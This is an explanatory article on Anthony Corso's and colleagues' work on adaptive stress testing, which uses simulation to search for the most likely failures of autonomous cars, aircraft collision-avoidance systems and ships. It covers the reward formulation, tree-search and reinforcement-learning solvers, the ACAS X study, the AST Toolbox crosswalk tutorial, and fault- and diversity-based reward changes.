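# Anthony Corso's work on adaptive stress testing for autonomous systems

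## What adaptive stress testing looks for, and how

Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses simulation to find how an autonomous system is most likely to fail. The system might be a car's driving software, or the software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A tester places it in a simulated world and lets a search algorithm control the random elements, such as a pedestrian's movements or the noise in a sensor. The algorithm looks for the most probable sequence of these events that ends in an accident. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, and much of the later work comes from Mykel Kochenderfer's laboratory at Stanford University. Researchers still use it. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to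 maritime systems, and Schmidt Sciences' page *Mykel Kochenderfer* describes a current project that applies it to large language models.

Anthony Corso came to the method after Ritchie Lee had started it. In the Library of Congress interview *Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2025), the Stanford researcher Duncan Eddy says that Corso and Harrison Delecki developed it further after Lee began it. According to his *Bio*, Corso received his PhD in aeronautics and astronautics from Stanford in 2021. He was a postdoctoral researcher there and directed the Stanford Center for AI Safety until 2024, and is now chief technology officer of Terra AI, which works on natural resource projects. At least four of his papers have adaptive stress testing in the title: a short general statement of the method, the paper on its software toolbox, a paper on changing the reward in car tests, and a 2022 paper on ethical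 dilemmas, which ML Anthology lists on its page *Koren, Mark*. His *Publications* page adds several related methods and a survey of the field. He did not co-write the 2015 paper or *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), which brought the method to cars and was first presented at a 2018 conference.

### Which failures are worth finding

The *system under test* is the system whose failures the tester is looking for, such as a driving policy. A *disturbance*, written $x$, is a random element of the environment that the tester controls, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or a sensor's error in one time step. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and disturbances in one simulation run. The *failure set*, $E$, contains the simulator states that count as failures, which for a car are usually collisions.

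AST treats the system as a *black box*. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), which Corso led, uses that term for a system whose internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A large neural network can therefore be a black box even to someone who has all its weights. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical model of the system and can prove that no failure exists, but it scales badly, so people who use it on large systems often analyse a simplified version or a single component. Black-box search handles the full software, but if it finds no failure, that doesn't prove none exists, because the search may have missed one.

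The survey distinguishes three tasks. *Falsification* means finding any disturbances that lead to a failure. *Most-likely failure analysis*, which is what AST does, means finding the failure with the highest probability under the model of the disturbances. *Failure probability estimation* means estimating the total probability that the system fails, which matters for acceptance and certification.

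The probability matters because in many domains some failure is nearly always possible. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), the full account of the original method, gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment, causing a crash no driver could avoid. A falsifier that controls the other car can produce this crash whether the driving software is good or bad, so the engineer learns nothing about the software. A probability model ranks such unlikely events lower.

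The ranking depends on the accuracy of the model, which the tester has to supply from data or expert judgement. If simulated pedestrians lunge more readily than real ones, the "most likely" failure will be the wrong one. Ranking by likelihood also doesn't filter out every useless result. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that AST still tends to return unavoidable accidents, and the same kinds repeatedly.

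### The formulation

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, state the problem as follows (they write $a$, for "environment action", where $x$ stands here):

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_t} P(s_0, x_0, \dots, s_t, x_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_t \in E$$

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable trajectory that ends in the failure set. It treats the search as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and each step earns a reward. The decision-maker is the *solver*, the algorithm that chooses disturbances to maximise the reward. The car and its software, which usually make the decisions, are part of the environment that responds to those disturbances.

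The simulator has to offer the solver three functions:

- **Initialize** resets the simulation to a given starting state.
- **Step** applies one disturbance and moves the simulation forward by one time step. It returns the probability of that transition and a flag for whether the new state lies in $E$.
- **IsTerminal** returns true if the run has reached $E$ or has hit its time limit, $T$.

None of this requires source code or gradients, and Step need not reveal the state it has produced.

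The reward that Koren and his coauthors print has three cases:

| Where the run stands after the step | Reward for the step |
|---|---|
| It has reached a failure | $0$ |
| Time has run out and nothing has failed | $-\alpha - \beta f(s)$ |
| It is still going | $-g(x) - \eta h(s)$ |

A run that reaches a failure gets zero for its last step, which is the best possible score. A run that times out without a failure receives a large penalty $\alpha$, plus an optional hint $\beta f(s)$. In the car example, $f$ is the final distance between car and pedestrian, so a near miss scores better than a wide miss, and the solver has something to improve on before it has seen a crash. Another optional hint, $\eta h(s)$, is given at every step. The remaining term, $g(x)$, accounts for probability, and Koren and his coauthors recommend making it proportional to $\log P(x)$.

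That recommendation conflicts with the minus sign in front of $g$. The logarithm of a probability is negative, and more so for rarer disturbances, so subtracting it rewards the solver for *unlikely* disturbances. They clearly meant the opposite, since they describe the term as promoting likely actions, and Lee and colleagues use $+\log p$ in the same place. The slip may come from the car experiments, which replace log probability with the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far a disturbance lies from its average relative to its normal spread. That distance grows as disturbances become more unusual, so the minus sign is correct there, and Corso and colleagues use it in the reward for their own car tests. The survey has a similar problem, since it lists $\log p$ as a *cost* to be minimised.

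With the sign corrected and the hints omitted, the reward is $0$ for a failure, $-\alpha$ for a run that times out, and $\log p(x \mid s)$ for every step before that. The reward uses logarithms because solvers add rewards, whereas the probability of a run is a product of step probabilities. The sum of the logs equals the log of that product.

Take three runs of three steps each, with $\alpha = 10{,}000$:

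| Run | Step probabilities | Probability of the run | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash after three unusual steps | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| Crash after one very unusual step | 0.01, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.0081 | −4.82 |
| No crash | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.32 − 10,000 |

The crash with one very unusual step scores highest, even though that step is the rarest single event in the table, because the crash as a whole is about eight times as probable as the other one. With the sign as printed, the other crash would score higher, at +6.91 against +4.82. The safe run is by far the most ordinary and scores far below both crashes, as it should.

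(The same table separates the survey's three tasks. A falsifier could stop at either crash. Most-likely failure analysis returns the one with probability 0.0081. If these were the only two crashes possible, the failure probability would be their sum, 0.0091.)

The penalty has to be larger than any difference in log probability between runs, or the solver will rank an uneventful run above an improbable crash. This is easy to do in practice.

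### Tree search over random seeds

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can serve as the solver. Lee's group used *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible choices from simulated runs and explores the promising branches more often. Each pass starts at the root, the initial state, and follows existing branches downward. At a node $s$ it takes the disturbance with the highest value of

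$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

where $Q$ is the average total reward that earlier passes collected after choosing $x$ there, $N(s)$ counts visits to the node, and $N(s,x)$ counts how often the search has tried $x$. The square root is a bonus for neglected options, and the constant $c$ sets its size. When the pass leaves the known tree, the algorithm adds one new node, plays the rest of the run with random disturbances, and uses the result to update $Q$ at every node along the way.

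This breaks down if disturbances are continuous, because there is always another acceleration to try. The search would never visit the same branch twice, and the averages would be meaningless. *Progressive widening* limits how quickly a node gains branches, so that old ones still get repeat visits. A node can gain a branch only while it has fewer than $kN(s)^{\alpha}$ of them, where $N(s)$ is its number of visits (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the penalty). With the values from the aircraft experiments, $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, a node with 100 visits has about 25 branches, and one with 1,000 visits has about 177.

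A second, more practical obstacle was that the collision avoidance software reached Lee's group as a compiled binary that kept its own internal state and exposed none of it. A tree search needs to return to earlier states, but the group could not read or restore the software's state. They therefore had the solver choose *random seeds*, the integers that start a random number generator. All the randomness in the simulator comes from that generator, so a given seed always produces the same disturbance from the same state, and a list of seeds identifies a state exactly. The algorithm returns to a state by resetting the simulator and replaying the list. Because it draws seeds uniformly, the disturbances follow the simulator's own probability model without the solver ever handling them. The algorithm outputs the best list of seeds from the entire search, which an engineer can replay to watch the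 failure happen.

Seeds have two drawbacks. Consecutive seeds, such as 4,182 and 4,183, produce unrelated disturbances, so the solver cannot make a small change to a good disturbance. One seed also fixes every random quantity in a time step.

### Deep reinforcement learning and the crosswalk comparison

*Deep reinforcement learning* (DRL) uses a neural network instead of a tree. The network maps the simulator's state to the average of a bell-shaped distribution, from which the solver samples the disturbance itself. Training shifts the network in small steps towards disturbances that earned more reward. Because DRL adjusts actual accelerations and noise values, it can refine them one by one. The basic form needs access to the simulator's state, but the survey describes a later version by Koren and Kochenderfer that uses the starting state and past disturbances instead.

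Koren and colleagues compared the two solvers on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The driving policy was a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following rule, and it ignored pedestrians not yet in the road. They knew this was unsafe and wanted to see whether AST would exploit it. At each time step, the solver set six numbers for each pedestrian: two components of acceleration and four errors in the car's measurement of position and velocity. They counted calls to Step, the slow part of the computation.

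| Scenario | MCTS calls | MCTS reward | MCTS reward with sensor noise set to zero | DRL calls | DRL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

DRL found a more probable crash than the tree search every time. Much of the difference comes from sensor noise. The tree search kept choosing seeds that added a little noise at every step, and those small penalties add up over a long run. But DRL's crashes are still more probable when the noise is excluded. The coupling of seeds hurts the tree search most with two pedestrians, because it cannot make one pedestrian move less erratically without also changing what the other does.

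The claim about speed is shakier. Koren and colleagues write that DRL needed less than 1% of the calls that MCTS did. Their own figures bear this out for two scenarios, but for the pedestrian at 4 m the share is 43%. The MCTS figures are also not raw counts. Each is the average over 100 runs *multiplied by* 100, to stand for the number of calls one would need to be confident in the result. Undo the multiplication and a single tree search hit its first collision after about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million calls. On that count DRL is roughly 6 and 16 times cheaper in two scenarios, and some 43 times more expensive in the one where the pedestrian starts 4 m away. (This is somewhat generous to MCTS, because a first collision is less than a finished search, whereas the DRL figures run to convergence.)

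AST returns the most likely failure that the solver found in the time it had, which may not be the most likely failure overall. The reward columns show that two solvers reached different results on the same three scenarios, so at least one of them had not found the most likely failure. Koren and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the general formulation, where they warn that the method can settle on a local optimum.

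### The ACAS X study

The method's first use has been its most consequential so far. Large transport and cargo aircraft in the United States and many other countries must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb, descend or hold when another aircraft gets too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing a successor, ACAS X, and Lee and colleagues stress-tested its prototypes as part of the validation team. The failure set consisted of *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft are closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment.

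The solver controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an advisory, with probabilities from a statistical model that earlier researchers had fitted to national radar data. The pilots obeyed a first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three. Sensors were free of noise. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Plain random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters at any time budget tested.

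The 18% is not an accident rate, because the encounters started from positions likely to lead to trouble and an adversary was flying the planes. The failures are more useful for showing how things went wrong. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the few seconds between an advisory and the pilot's response, so a pilot who followed the instruction to climb was by then below the other plane and climbed towards it. In others, a pilot first manoeuvred hard against the advisory, or manoeuvred suddenly towards a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged these failures to be even less likely in reality than in their model, because real pilots get a traffic alert beforehand and the simulator left that out. The three-aircraft search found a different kind of failure. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare geometries all three received conflicting messages, got the same instruction,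 and closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

A regulator who is about to replace one system with another also wants to know whether the new one fails anywhere that the old one would have coped. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues test this by running two simulators on the same seeds, one with each system. The reward rises when the system under test fails and falls when the baseline fails. It also rises when the baseline's aircraft miss each other widely, and it adds the log probabilities of both runs. The tree search needs no changes because the pair works as one larger simulator that takes seeds.

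They searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters for cases where ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS did not, keeping the ten best paths from each encounter, 27,000 in all. Of these, 28 were such cases. A reverse search of the same size, for cases where only TCAS failed, found 39. Several paths can come from one encounter, so it is probably better to compare the number of distinct starting encounters. The 28 paths came from 10 encounters and the 39 from 22, which favours ACAS X more strongly. Some of the ACAS X failures were traceable to its design. It alerts later than TCAS, which spares pilots many needless warnings, but the later alert can leave too little time when aircraft climb or descend very fast.

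ACAS X is estimated to reduce near mid-air collisions by 17% to 54% relative to TCAS. Those estimates came from ordinary simulation over large sets of encounters, one with 75 million, not from AST. AST found the rare cases that such sampling hardly ever reaches, and Lee and colleagues reported them to the development team while the design could still change. They say the results contributed to the certification case. The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018.

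## The AST Toolbox and a worked test at a crosswalk

The AST Toolbox is a free Python package that lets engineers run adaptive stress testing on their own simulators. It comes from the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL), which Kochenderfer directs. Xiaobai Ma, Mark Koren, Corso, Katie Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer wrote a paper about it, *AST Toolbox: An Adaptive Stress Testing Framework for Validation of Autonomous Systems*. Koren and colleagues list the paper as submitted to IROS, a large robotics conference, in 2019, but it was probably never published. Corso's *Publications* page omits it, and *POMDPStressTesting.jl* (Moss, 2021) cites the earlier paper on cars as the reference for the toolbox.

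One example from the Ma paper, *cartpole*, remains in the general formulation. In this standard exercise, a controller pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright on it. The controller is a neural network, and the disturbance is an extra push on the cart at each time step. A failure occurs when the pole tips too far or the cart moves too far from its starting point. A run without a failure receives a penalty of 10,000 points, plus up to 1,000 more depending on how far the final state was from failing.

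It is hard to say who wrote which part of the code. The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory's *Authors* page credits only the laboratory. Koren's doctoral thesis, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* (2021), presents the toolbox as its final contribution. Moss thanks Koren, Ma and Corso for their work on it, but none of these sources credits Corso with a particular module.

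### What the user supplies

Reinforcement learning libraries require a standard interface through which software accepts an action and returns an observation and a reward. Gym is a widely used version of this interface, but few driving or flight simulators come with it. According to the AST Toolbox's *Usage* page, the user writes three Python classes, and a component called ASTEnv combines them into a Gym environment. The toolbox's solvers build on Garage, an existing reinforcement learning library.

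- **ASTSimulator** wraps the user's simulator. It must be able to run a list of disturbances from a given start, report whether a failure has occurred, and pass on whatever the reward needs, such as the positions of the car and the pedestrian.
- **ASTReward** turns that information into a score for each step.
- **ASTSpaces** sets the limits on each disturbance, and on each quantity that the solver can observe.

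The user also chooses three settings. The first is whether the simulation runs in *open loop*, where the solver supplies all the disturbances before the run begins, as when a simulator reads a scenario from a file, or in *closed loop*, where it supplies them one step at a time. The second is whether the solver has access to the simulator's state. Access can make the search faster, but it requires a closed-loop simulation. Without access, the solver chooses disturbances based on the starting conditions and its own earlier disturbances. The third is whether every run begins from the same state or from a new one drawn from a range. Drawing new states lets a single search cover many versions of a scenario.

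The `open_loop` setting makes little difference when the state is hidden, because the simulator then returns nothing that could change the solver's next choice. The AST Toolbox's *Tutorial* describes its example as open-loop but sets `open_loop` to false in the code that runs it, and for this reason the mismatch has little effect.

### The crosswalk test

The tutorial puts a car 35 m from a crosswalk, travelling at 11.17 m/s (25 mph). The car uses a modified Intelligent Driver Model, as in Koren's earlier comparison of tree search with deep reinforcement learning, and a filter smooths its noisy measurements. One pedestrian starts 4 m to the side of the car's path and walks towards it at 1 m/s. If neither changed speed, the car would reach the crosswalk after about 3.1 seconds. The pedestrian would then be 0.9 m short of the centre of the car's path, so the solver doesn't have to change much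 to cause a collision.

At each step it sets the same six numbers as in Koren's comparison: two accelerations and four measurement errors. A run lasts at most 50 steps and earns these rewards:

| What happened at this step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car hit the pedestrian | 0 |
| Time ran out without a crash | −100,000, minus 10,000 for every metre between car and pedestrian |
| Neither | minus the Mahalanobis distance of the disturbance |

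A run that ends with the pedestrian 2 m from the car therefore loses 120,000 points on its last step. If the pedestrian were half a metre closer, the run would lose 5,000 fewer points.

The Mahalanobis distance, the measure of how unusual a disturbance is, has a simple form here because every average is zero and the six numbers vary independently:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{6} \frac{x_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

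where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the $i$-th number. The variance is 0.01 for acceleration across the road and 0.1 for everything else. An acceleration of 0.3 m/s² across the road, with the other five numbers at zero, has a distance of 3. The same acceleration along the road has a distance of only 0.95. The model thus treats a pedestrian who veers sideways as much more ordinary than one who speeds up or slows down, and a user with real data on pedestrians might well want to change that. (The tutorial's text gives a different formula for ordinary steps, $-\log(1 + \text{likelihood})$, which would reward *unlikely* disturbances. The code doesn't use it.)

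The solver is a neural network with a memory of earlier steps, which it needs because the simulator's state is hidden. Training runs for 101 rounds of 5,000 simulation steps each. By the end, the best return should be around −100.

A return of about −100 doesn't show how unusual a crash is, because it mixes the size of the disturbances with the length of the run. Six independent draws from a normal distribution lie, on average, about 2.35 from their mean by the distance measure used here, so 43 steps of ordinary noise would also add up to about −100. If the crash comes at step 43, the disturbances are of normal size and only their direction is unusual, whereas at step 20 they are about twice the normal size. An engineer has to look at the run itself to tell the difference.

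The best return in the tutorial's sample output is −102, as expected, but the worst is −24,631, which is impossible with these constants. Within the tutorial's limits on disturbances, a run that ends in a crash loses at most about 1,100 points, and a run without a crash loses at least 100,000. The output also lists 80 runs in the final round, but 5,000 steps at no more than 50 per run would make at least 100 runs. The output presumably comes from an earlier configuration.

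### Why the score can pick the wrong crash

The tutorial uses Mahalanobis distance as a stand-in for probability. For a single step that works, since a smaller distance always means a more probable disturbance. It goes wrong when the solver adds up the steps. For normally distributed disturbances,

$$\log P(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, d(x)^2 + \text{constant}$$

so the more probable of two equally long runs is the one with the smaller sum of *squared* distances. The code adds the distances without squaring them. Here are four short runs, in two pairs:

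| Distances, step by step | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 36 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 6 |

The code ranks (3, 0) above (2, 2), although (2, 2) is about 1.6 times as probable. It gives the two six-step runs the same score, although the run with six small disturbances is about 3.3 million times as probable as the run with a single huge one. In general, the score penalizes a single large disturbance too little and small disturbances spread over many steps too much.

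This also casts some doubt on the earlier comparison of solvers. Koren's group scored both solvers with the Mahalanobis distance, so the scoring may account for some of the gap between them. Deep reinforcement learning may still have found the more probable crashes, but the reward totals penalize the tree search too heavily for adding a little sensor noise at every step.

A user could easily fix this by returning half the squared distance, since the tutorial's code already computes the squared distance before taking the square root in its last line. That would rank runs of equal length correctly. To compare runs of different lengths, the user would also have to include the constant once per step. The penalty for a run without a crash would still be large enough, because a run could not lose more than about 12,000 points from disturbances within the tutorial's limits.

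### Searching without a hint, and with an expensive simulator

The crosswalk test has a convenient measure of how close a run came to failure, but many systems have no such measure. Koren's thesis covers a solver for these cases, based on *Go-Explore*, an algorithm developed for video games with very rare rewards. The solver keeps an archive of states it has reached, returns to one of them, and explores from there, so it doesn't have to find its way back to a promising position by luck. Koren reports that it found failures without hints in domains where tree search and deep reinforcement learning found none. It requires a simulator that can save a state and restore it exactly.

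Koren also brought the *backward algorithm* to adaptive stress testing, in work that Corso did not coauthor. The algorithm starts with a failure that another solver has found and trains a neural network from a point in that run a few steps before the crash. Once the network can cause a failure from there, training moves to an earlier point, and so on back to the start. The network can depart from the original run and may find a more probable failure.

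Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the backward algorithm to save time on detailed simulators. They first found a crash in a crude simulator, then used it as the starting run for the detailed one. If training moved back five times in a row without finding a failure, they rejected the crash as a product of the crude simulation. They tried this on the crosswalk with four kinds of difference between the two simulators:

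| What the crude simulator lacked | Crude steps | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Detailed steps, ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short time steps (0.5 s instead of 0.1 s) | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Precise numbers (it rounded to one decimal) | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| The filter on the car's measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| A realistic laser-based perception system | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

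The new method saves time only if crude steps run much faster than detailed ones, which they usually do. Counting both kinds together, it needed more steps in three of the four cases, and almost three times as many when the filter was missing. On DriveSim, NVIDIA's detailed driving simulator, the backward algorithm found a crash in 4,060 steps over 10 hours, or about 9 seconds a step. At that speed, the 44,800 steps of an ordinary search would take more than four and a half days. The DriveSim test did not include an ordinary search for comparison, and the car was still running the simple driver model, so the test mostly shows that the toolbox can work with an industrial simulator.

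Starting from the network already trained in the crude simulator often helped a great deal. With the filter missing, it cut the number of steps needed in the detailed simulator from 18,600 to 2,750. But in other trials the trained network found no failure where a fresh one did, perhaps because its earlier training had left it exploring too little. Koren and his coauthors suggest trying the trained network first and starting from scratch if it finds no failure.

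### Upkeep and related packages

The Python toolbox is dated. An index entry for the code repository, Stanford Intelligent Systems Lab's *Adaptive Stress Testing Toolbox* (2018), lists the last change in December 2022 and 22 open issues as of August 2025. The project description still lists the package as actively developed, but it also says to install it only through Docker, which bundles software with its dependencies, because updates to other packages have broken the normal installation. The tutorial code uses TensorFlow, a machine learning library, in an old session-based style that the library has since replaced. Someone starting a new project would probably do better to borrow the design than to build on the code.

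Moss had helped with the Python toolbox and wanted something faster that also worked with the laboratory's other decision-making software, so he wrote POMDPStressTesting.jl in the programming language Julia. It offers tree search, deep reinforcement learning, random search as a baseline, and the *cross-entropy method*, which samples many disturbances, keeps the ones that came closest to failure, shifts its sampling towards them and repeats. According to SISL's documentation, the cross-entropy solver is adapted from Corso's package CrossEntropyMethod.jl. Moss and his colleagues used the Julia software to test how a commercial flight management system, then still in development, predicts an aircraft's path. The last change shown on the repository page, SISL's *POMDPStressTesting.jl* (2020), is from February 2024.

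NASA's Ames Research Center has its own Julia package, AdaStress.jl. It combines adaptive stress testing with decision trees, which are used to look for patterns across failures, so engineers get an explanation of the failures as well as a list of them. SISL, the Stanford laboratory, returned to Python for its newer *ASTRA-RL Toolbox* (2025), which applies the approach to language models and uses reinforcement learning to improve the models that test them.

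### Recent use on ships and in aviation

Adaptive stress testing is now part of the standard literature in aviation. The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) cites four papers on the method, including one Corso led on changing the reward in car tests.

Norwegian researchers have applied AST to ships. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* tests a ship's collision avoidance system against several other ships at once, all controlled by the solver. An earlier version with a single opposing ship had produced only near misses. The ship simulator combines components from different suppliers, which may keep their internal workings secret. The solver therefore has access to only part of the state and needs a network with memory, as in the crosswalk tutorial. When a solver sets a vessel's acceleration at every moment, the vessel tends to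 swerve and chase in ways no real ship would. Here the solver sets a new waypoint only after the vessel has reached the last one, and each waypoint must bring the vessel closer to its destination. These constraints rule out some unrealistic manoeuvres, so the reward doesn't have to penalise them. The trained solver also worked against a different version of the collision avoidance software, which could reduce the effort of testing each new release.

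In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel tested an earlier version of the navigation software for milliAmpere 2, a small driverless passenger ferry in Trondheim. They compared direct control of the disturbances with control through random seeds, the technique from the original aircraft study. About 9% of runs ended in a collision with direct control and 8.1% with seeds, so the simpler interface worked nearly as well. In most of the collisions they first found, another vessel had rammed the ferry while it was standing still, which didn't indicate a fault in the ferry's software. They changed the definition of failure to require that the ferry be moving, then reviewed the highest-scoring collisions by hand to pick out the realistic ones.

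## Making the failures useful: fault, variety and readable descriptions

The ferry team sorted its collisions by hand because it could learn nothing about the ferry's software from many of them. Corso and Peter Du, of the University of Illinois, had faced the same problem with cars in 2019. They were joint first authors of the paper on changing the reward, which made one change to deal with unavoidable crashes and another to deal with repeated ones.

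### Counting only crashes that are the car's fault

To decide who is at fault, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. If everyone followed the rules, there would be no collisions. Since people don't, the rules are more useful for assigning responsibility. A driver is responsible for a crash if they failed to make a *proper response* once the situation became dangerous.

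"Dangerous" depends on a minimum safe distance. For a car moving at speed $v_1$ behind something moving the same way at $v_2$, it is

$$d = \left[ v_1\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_1+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_2^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

The first two terms give the distance the car covers during its response time $\rho$ if it accelerates at $a$, the maximum the rules allow. The third is its stopping distance at $b_{\min}$, the minimum braking the rules require. The last is the stopping distance of whatever is in front if it brakes as hard as possible, at $b_{\max}$. The brackets turn a negative result into zero. A similar formula covers sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only when both gaps are too small.

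The proper response depends on which gap became unsafe last. If it was the gap ahead, the car has to brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder after its response time. If it was the sideways gap, the car only has to stop moving sideways towards the other party.

Corso and colleagues then narrowed the failure set. With $f_{\text{imp}}$ as the fraction of time steps in which the car responded improperly, a crash counts only if that fraction exceeds a threshold:

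$$E_{\text{RSS}} = \{\tau \in E : f_{\text{imp}}(\tau) > f_{\text{crit}}\}$$

They tested this on the crosswalk with one pedestrian, training a deep reinforcement learning solver with each reward. They then drew 1,000 disturbance sequences from each trained solver and recorded every run in which the car and pedestrian collided. With the standard reward, the car was blameless in most of the crashes. With the RSS reward, every crash included some improper driving, and in most of them the car was at fault for more than 25% of the time steps. They did not filter out blameless crashes, so the solver itself had stopped producing them.

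In one crash from the standard search, the car slows as the pedestrian approaches, and the pedestrian walks into its side as it passes. In one from the RSS search, sensor noise hides the danger and the car drives into a pedestrian who has walked out in front of it, which is a failure an engineer can do something about.

The reward as printed contains another sign error. A run that times out without a qualifying crash receives $-\alpha - \beta f_{\text{imp}}$, with $\alpha = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 1{,}000$ in the standard version of the reward. A run in which the car drove improperly half the time would therefore score −10,500, and one with faultless driving −10,000. Corso and colleagues wanted improper driving to raise the score, because they expected runs with more of it to be closer to a crash. The search succeeded anyway, so either the code had the right sign or the term hardly mattered.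 Even with the sign corrected, the term guides the search less well than the distance it replaces, because $f_{\text{imp}}$ is zero in every run that never became dangerous, whether the car missed the pedestrian by two metres or by ten.

Filtering by blame also discards some crashes that an engineer would want to see, because a car can be blameless under RSS even when it could have avoided the crash. In the side collision, the sideways gap became unsafe last, so the car met its obligations by driving straight on, but a more cautious driver might have stopped and let the pedestrian cross. Corso and colleagues used only the RSS rules for keeping a distance ahead and to the side, so their test doesn't penalise a lack of caution before the danger begins. The search also returns the most likely failure among those the rules blame on the car, rather than the most likely failure overall. If blameless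 crashes are more common, a developer who looks only at the filtered list will misjudge how the car usually crashes.

The verdicts also depend on the parameters. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero, because the simulated driver reacts instantly, and the required braking to 0.7 times gravity, or 6.9 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. At 11.17 m/s, the speed in the toolbox's tutorial, the gap between a car and a pedestrian in its path then counts as unsafe only below 9.1 m. With a response time of one second, the threshold would be 22.4 m.

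Suppose a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead of this car, and the car immediately brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 12.5 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 2 m/s. Under the published settings, the gap becomes unsafe shortly before the impact, and the car is at fault for the last 0.4 seconds because it isn't braking hard enough. If the required braking is halved, the gap in the same crash is unsafe from the start, but the car is blameless throughout because 5 m/s² is more than the rules require. Corso and colleagues warn that industrial users should choose the parameters with care, since the choice affects which failures AST discovers.

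Whether a crash meets the threshold also depends on how long the simulation lasts, because $f_{\text{imp}}$ is a fraction of the whole run. Adding five seconds of uneventful driving at the start lowers the fraction and could stop a culpable crash from counting. A threshold on the number of improper seconds would avoid this problem.

### Looking for different crashes

For the second weakness, Corso and colleagues pay the solver for crashes that differ from those it already has. They cut each path into the same number of segments, $n$, and replace each segment with its centre, $c$. The *dissimilarity* of two paths is the average distance between matching centres:

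$$D(\tau_1,\tau_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert c_1^i - c_2^i \rVert$$

If two paths have three segments each and are identical except that the centres of their last segments are 3 m apart, their dissimilarity is 1 m. A crash used to earn a reward of zero. It now earns $\gamma$ times its average dissimilarity to the best crashes found so far, where $\gamma$ is a constant the user sets. The rest of the reward is unchanged.

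The test used two cars, one behind the other, and a pedestrian on each side of the crosswalk. The second car started 17 m behind the first and was slightly faster. A failure meant that the first car came within half a metre of a pedestrian, or that the cars came within half a metre of each other. Corso and colleagues ran the tree search for the same number of iterations with each reward and asked for 25 failures:

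| Kind of failure | Standard reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car brakes too little and gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

In all 25 failures from the standard search, the first car stopped well short of the crosswalk and a pedestrian walked up to it. An engineer would conclude from these that the driving policy was fine. The search with the new reward found two real weaknesses in the same computing time, though 15 of its 25 failures were still of the useless kind. That isn't surprising, since a pedestrian can approach a stopped car along many paths and the measure counts each one as new.

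It can also miss differences that matter. Cutting every path into the same number of segments removes most of the information about speed, so a car that goes straight through the crosswalk at 5 m/s looks much like one that does so at 10 m/s. Because the bonus is weighed against probability, a large $\gamma$ favours a strange crash over a likely one. The 25 failures are cases to investigate, and their proportions don't show how often each kind would happen. That depends on the failure distribution, which gives the probabilities of different runs given that a failure occurs.

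Combining the two rewards is the obvious next step, because the RSS filter would remove most or all of those 15 pedestrian-induced failures. Corso and colleagues left this to future work.

### Descriptions in place of single crashes

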